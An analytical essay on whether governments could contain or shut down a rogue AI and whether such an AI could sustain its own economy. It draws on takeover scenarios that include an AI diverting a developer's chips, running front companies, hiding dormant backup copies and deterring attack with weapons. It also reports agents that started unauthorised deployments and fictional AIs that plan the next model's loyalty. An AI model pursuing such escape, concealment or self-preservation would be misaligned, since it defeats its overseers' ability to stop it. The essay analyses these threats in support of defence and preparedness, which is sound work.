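Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about advanced AI, argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. He is mainly concerned with stopping the development of dangerous models, which would require governments to find large groups of chips and monitor their use. They could probably still do this because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and a few factories make the best AI chips.

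He expects this to become harder as chips spread and methods improve. Estimates of progress in training methods imply that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years at the low rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the high rate. The range is too wide for useful planning, but even at the low rate, many more organisations could do the run. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, it may be able to run on only a few chips, and no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

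Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose control. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of an autonomous model, and six as difficult, including society's dependence on AI. These ratings are his own judgements. The rise in the five largest companies' share of compute also weakens part of his argument, though he is right that the number of chips elsewhere can grow at the same time. He sees no clear sign that would show governments were running out of time, so he recommends acting early. The drawback is that governments might restrict chip sales and monitor data centres to prevent a danger that never appears.

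Preparing society to survive a shutdown is less controversial. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a graded response to a hostile AI, starting with closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, then cutting off networks and compute, and in the worst case shutting down power. He separates containment from removing the threat because an AI could leave dormant copies that restart when the restrictions end.

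Food stocks, medical supplies and backup power would make long restrictions easier to bear. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. Two other papers published by RAND also favour preparing in advance. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) recommends making resilience a core part of national AI strategy, and Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) favours preserving leaders' options however AI develops. These preparations would also help in a war, a natural disaster or another faulty software update, so they could repay their cost even if no AI ever escaped.

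Gruetzemacher adds that a well-prepared society might deter an AI from trying to take control. That is less certain, because it assumes the AI weighs its chances carefully and has something to lose by failing. An AI that expected its developers to delete it anyway might try despite poor odds. Easier shutdowns could also lead governments to order them too readily, perhaps for political reasons. Some participants in RAND's exercises raised civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into products.

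## What it would take for a rogue AI to have an economy of its own

A fugitive AI has little to ration, because it runs on machines that other people own. A more powerful AI might control power stations, factories and chip plants. It could then respond to an attack by reallocating its resources, much as Germany did after the raids on Schweinfurt. This is probably the best objection to comparing rogue AIs with parasites. Whether the objection holds depends on how much of its supply the AI controls.

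| What the AI runs | What it decides | Whose cooperation it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's data centres, from within | Which jobs the chips do | The chips' owners, power companies, repair staff |
| Firms whose staff and suppliers work for pay | Budgets, orders and contracts | Employees, suppliers, banks, courts |
| A productive base that works without people | Power, mining, manufacturing and repair | Nobody's |

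### Running a developer's data centres from within

A large AI developer has something very like a civilian sector, because many of its chips serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That was 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. Epoch AI has also collected press reports of spending by OpenAI in 2024 and by Anthropic in 2025.

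The last row of the table is a projection for a fictional company in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems take over AI research and then escape human control. In the scenario's *Compute Forecast*, the company uses 35 percent of its compute for experiments and 20 percent for generating training data. Most of the rest goes to training runs and customers, at about 20 percent each.

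| Company and year | Research and training | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion (69%) | $1.8 billion (31%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Fictional leading company, 2027 | About 80% | About 20% |

The split is approximate. Epoch AI has elsewhere estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training in 2024. But the customers' share clearly rose within a year, so a developer can change the split quickly.

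Suppose an AI controlled the software that assigns OpenAI's chips to jobs, and cloud companies then took away half of those chips. The AI could disconnect the customers and keep every research job running on the equivalent of 870,000 H100s. That would be real reallocation, on a far larger scale than any escaped AI could manage. Research also has some slack. Epoch AI notes that research chips sit idle more often than chips in a final training run, because jobs fail and researchers wait between experiments.

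Customers also pay for the chips, though. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at $16.3 billion, or about $45 million a day. Without customers, the income would stop but the bills would continue. The AI may also be unable to reallocate some of the compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on a fleet perhaps a quarter as large as OpenAI's, and OpenAI may be unable to move those chips to research. Around a billion people use OpenAI's products, so an AI that cut them off would soon be noticed.

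An AI that wanted to stay hidden could divert only what the staff didn't check. METR found in spring 2026 that agents inside four large developers could start small unauthorised deployments but would struggle to sustain them, as Wiblin explains in *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

The fictional AI in *AI 2027* doesn't need to divert resources. By September 2027, the company is running 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed. The copies do most of the company's research, handle its cybersecurity, and plan to make the next model loyal to themselves. The AI sees no reason to escape from a data centre where people keep giving it more responsibility. But the company's safety team can still propose suspending it, and the managers can agree.

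Companies outside the developer can also stop the chips. Cloud companies own nearly all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held roughly 700,000 of Amazon's own AI chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. If Anthropic was the only user, as Epoch AI presumes, the site provided about two-fifths of Anthropic's compute. Amazon or the electricity supplier could shut it down without asking Anthropic. Google and Meta own most of their data centres, so no outside owner could shut those down, but the power company or the technicians still could.

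### Directing firms whose people work for pay

An AI could get more control over its supplies by running companies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in his essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems with only human-level ability could overpower humanity through numbers. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. In his scenario, these copies could earn money and rent more hardware.

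That number is high but not absurd. If each H100-equivalent counts as one card, OpenAI's fleet could have held about 109,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. If each copy worked on 295 texts at once, roughly the most an H100 can handle, the fleet would have run 32 million agents. Karnofsky was writing about the mid-2030s, when fleets may be far larger.

But all those copies would depend on whoever owned the servers. Karnofsky accepts that people could attack the few places where most of the servers stood. The AIs would therefore need what he calls "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies would own it on paper, and the authorities might see only an ordinary company. He offers this as an illustration of what might happen. The arrangement would be vulnerable, like any front company, because it would need somebody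 to keep signing the documents.

A company would give the AI most of what a blockaded state needs. The AI could close one product line to save another, draw on inventories and credit, redesign products and change suppliers. Human managers already do this. During the 2021 chip shortage, General Motors and Ford put the chips they had into their most profitable trucks. An AI that ran several firms could also move money and parts among them.

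Each of those adjustments depends on people who can refuse. Employees can resign, banks can freeze accounts and courts can appoint someone else to run the business. But they first have to know that something is wrong, and employees have to care more about it than about their wages. An AI that paid on time and broke no obvious laws might keep its workforce for years.

A rogue AI's exposure would depend partly on how many people it needed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, debates this with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She thinks the number could eventually fall to thousands, and that a small group of willing or coerced helpers could then keep an AI population going. Lee doubts this because the remaining jobs would be scattered around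 the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

Neither has counted how many people each step of production needs. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and record those numbers. The map would also help defenders by showing them whose cooperation matters most.

### What a self-sufficient AI would have to replace

In a January 2026 post on her newsletter, *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. It would need chips and power, the industries that make them, and robots to build and maintain those industries. An AI could threaten people long before it met this standard, and might survive for years without meeting it by using up the resources it already had.

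The table gives rough engineering figures for how long different supplies would last.

| Supply | How long it lasts without deliveries | What replacing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel for backup generators | One to three days | Refineries and tankers |
| Gas from a pipeline | Hours to days | Wells, compressors and pipes |
| Nuclear fuel | Up to about two years | Enrichment and fuel plants |
| Solar panels | 25 years or more | Glass, silicon and metals |
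| Batteries and inverters | 10 to 15 years | Chemicals and electronics |
| Cooling pumps and fans | Several years | Motors, bearings and seals |
| Accelerators | Probably five years or more | Chip plants and memory plants |
| Robots | Weeks to years, depending on the work | Motors, gears, sensors, batteries and other robots |

Electricity would usually run out first. A data centre powered by a gas pipeline could shut down within days, even if its chips still worked. One with its own solar panels and batteries could run for a decade or more if something cleaned the panels and replaced the failed electronics.

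Chips are the hardest item to make. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and each machine contains about 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. An AI that captured one would still need replacement parts, pure chemicals and very flat mirrors, along with the other machines in the plant. A plan for robotic industry on the Moon, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised in his newsletter, starts with gases, crude metals and solar cells, which are simpler to make. The robots don't make all their own electronics until the sixth generation of equipment, after a few decades.

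If an AI's economy grew in that order, the AI would probably still import chips after it could make nearly everything else. Chips are also easy to stockpile and smuggle, so a blockade would have to last longer than the stockpile.

### How long a cut-off cluster could run

In 2025 large cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five to six years. That is an accounting estimate of how long a server stays worth using, and many would run for longer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) provides better evidence on failures. It lists what interrupted 54 days of Meta's training on 16,384 H100 accelerators. Faulty accelerators caused 148 interruptions, and faults in their memory caused another 72. If each of these faults had permanently disabled a different accelerator, about 9 percent would be lost per year.

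Many of the cards probably worked again after a restart or a repair, so 9 percent may be too high for new hardware, though old hardware can do worse. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov and colleagues, 2020) covers an American machine that had 18,688 graphics processors and ran for nearly seven years. Its operators had to rework the processors three times, twice because of their mechanical assembly and once because of their circuit boards. A cut-off AI would have to do such work itself.

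The next table uses the 9 percent rate and an invented rate of 30 percent for an ageing or badly cooled fleet. The last column shows how many eight-card servers would still have eight working cards if nobody repaired anything.

| Years after the last delivery | Cards working at 9% loss a year | Cards working at 30% loss a year | Complete servers at 9% loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 70% | 47% |
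| 3 | 75% | 34% | 10% |
| 5 | 62% | 17% | 2% |
| 10 | 39% | 3% | Under 0.1% |

After five years at the lower rate, 62 percent of the cards still work, but hardly any server is complete. A technician could reallocate the working cards by moving them out of broken servers to assemble full ones. Without a technician or a capable robot, the AI would have to run smaller models on incomplete servers.

A large cluster could still keep some copies of the AI running for a long time. If 700,000 chips failed at 30 percent a year, about 20,000 would remain after ten years, enough to run more than 1,200 copies of a model that needs sixteen chips, provided that power, cooling and repairs held out. Meanwhile, the AI would fall behind the outside world. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate,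 the computing power sold each quarter would be nearly 16 times as large after three years, while the cut-off cluster would have lost at least a quarter of its chips.

### The argument that AI will get there

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes the most detailed economic case that machines could run and expand an industrial economy. He assumes an AI that can do any work a person can do remotely, and argues that it could therefore operate robots. He then uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In his model, robots and chips replace workers, and the economy reinvests its output in building more of everything. He uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

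Binder finds that output would double in about a year, or well under two years including construction time. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of total output. If the economy reinvested only half of what it produced, it would double every 20 months.

The start would be slower because hardly any of the factories exist yet. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double after the AI arrives. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two.

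This model assumes fixed proportions, like the models Olson attacked. That is probably a cautious assumption for estimating growth, since, as Binder points out, a real economy would find better methods. But it would make the economy look too fragile in a blockade.

Binder answers sceptics by saying that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone released from the other tasks could do the remaining one. This is less reassuring for a rogue AI than for an ordinary investor, because it assumes people are willing to do that task. If they refused, the AI might lose all the production that depended on it. The AI would have to automate the task, or find people who would do it, before its stocks ran out.

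In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, expect growth in three phases: AI directing human workers, then self-reproducing machines, and finally manufacturing with atomic precision. They consider whether output could eventually double every week, and where natural resources would limit growth. In the first phase, the AI would still depend on human workers, a weakness it would share with any company that employs people. Weekly doubling would require technology that nobody has built, so it is much more speculative than Binder's estimate.

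### What robots can't do yet

Manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are still not very useful, and Lee and Cotra disagree about why. Cotra suspects that the main problem is software, in which case better AI could suddenly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, which lack a person's sense of touch.

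Past uses of remotely controlled machines give Cotra some support. Binder notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also worked underwater and performed surgery through machines. A fairly crude machine can evidently do skilled work when a good enough mind controls it. But those machines are expensive, and people maintain them.

Lee's better argument is about maintenance. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. A robot that wore out sooner would never pay for itself. Even one that lasted for years would save nothing if repairs cost as much as the labour it replaced, about $5,000 a week. Nobody has published figures for humanoid robots doing varied industrial work around the clock, so it is hard to tell how close they are to this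 limit.

An AI fighting for survival would not need its robots to be profitable. It could accept robots that broke every week if it had enough parts and other robots to fix them. Much of its workforce would then be busy with repairs, just as a rogue AI on hacked computers uses most of its compute to find new ones if their owners remove it quickly.

IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a factory near Mount Fuji where robots have assembled other robots since 2001. The Japanese company FANUC runs it around the clock. The factory still relies on an economy of human workers for its electricity, metals and chips, and its automatic assembly has not led to automatic mining, chipmaking and repair in the quarter century since it began.

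Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if every semiconductor worker disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. He admits that he doesn't know the industry well, so his estimate is a guess. Much of what those workers know about particular machines is not written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work because doing so is profitable, and that a more general AI could learn by trial and error. Her first reply depends on chip companies letting AI systems learn the work.

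The forecasts are correspondingly far apart.

| Source | When AI could do without people |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | By mid-2030 in the scenario |
| Cotra | Possibly by 2031, more likely than not by 2036 |
| Lee | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years; median 50 years; 10–20% chance of never |

The date in *AI 2027* is part of a story, and the scenario's writers now stress that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were later. In the story, about two and a half years pass between superintelligence and independence from people, which is faster than in Binder's model. Binder assumes no superintelligence and no new technology, so his slower timeline doesn't contradict the scenario, but his calculation can't support the scenario's date either.

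Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes the bottlenecks that sceptics say will slow AI research from those they say will slow factories and permits. The scenario's answer to the research bottlenecks is that better researchers can use existing compute more efficiently. This is reasonable because about half of recent progress has come from better methods. But more efficient algorithms do not repair electrical transformers, so this does not answer most of Lee's objections.

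Cotra also mentions that a superintelligent AI might skip robots and design microscopic machines that build copies of themselves from common elements, as bacteria do. Such an AI would need no chip plants, and very little of the evidence about present-day industry would apply to it. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI could probably do this, but thinks it could take decades. There is little evidence to decide between their views.

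### More to reallocate and more to attack

An economy that doubled every year could divert most of its construction to other uses if it were attacked. Suppose it starts the year with 100 factories, loses 10 to wear, builds 110 and ends with 200. If an attack forced it to stop growing, it would need to build only 10 factories a year to replace the worn ones. The other ten-elevenths of its construction could go into repairing damage, making spare parts or producing weapons. No state in either world war had that much investment it could postpone.

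Diverting industry from other uses would help a rogue AI only if the machines could do the new work and the materials could reach them. Cranes and steelworks, for example, can't make lithography mirrors. The AI's factories would also depend on power lines, roads and data links, which an attacker could target, as the Allies targeted German railways in 1944.

A productive base is also hard to hide. OpenAI's fleet used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Supplying that from solar power alone would take roughly 150 square kilometres of panels and a great many batteries. A large gas plant takes less land but needs a pipeline. Chip plants are few, fragile and slow to rebuild, more like the synthetic oil works at Leuna than the bearing shops that German officials dispersed. An AI that owns more can reallocate more, but it also gives an attacker more targets, as the Islamic State found when it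 began to tax and govern.

Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could protect a headquarters by putting it underground, dividing it among many sites or building enough weapons to make people hesitate to attack. Going underground would protect the servers, but they would still need power and a way to get rid of heat. Dividing the base would make each site less important but would require more links between them. Weapons are the most serious possibility. An AI that could threaten cities might keep its power stations running because no government dared to bomb them, and its ability to reallocate electricity would then matter much less.

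The AI would also have to survive the years it took to build all this. An AI that investigators were already hunting could hardly order a chip plant. In *AI 2027*, the AI stays useful, and people build the robot economy for it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that a misaligned AI could move against humanity as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without people. In the scenario's final months, factories and solar panels spread across prairies and icecaps while public trust in the AI keeps growing.

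Defenders would therefore have the most power over the AI when they had the least reason to use it. They also couldn't treat robot factories alone as a warning sign. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the scenario, told a reporter that even a future in which people kept control of AI might have "special economic zones" full of robot factories. The factories might look the same whether or not people could still stop them, so the owners could find out only by testing, for example by regularly shutting down parts of the system and checking that they stayed off.

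An AI with a productive base could also keep backup copies of itself on small hidden machines. Bombing its power stations might destroy its economy and its ability to fight a war, but defenders would then have to search for the hidden copies, which could keep running without either.
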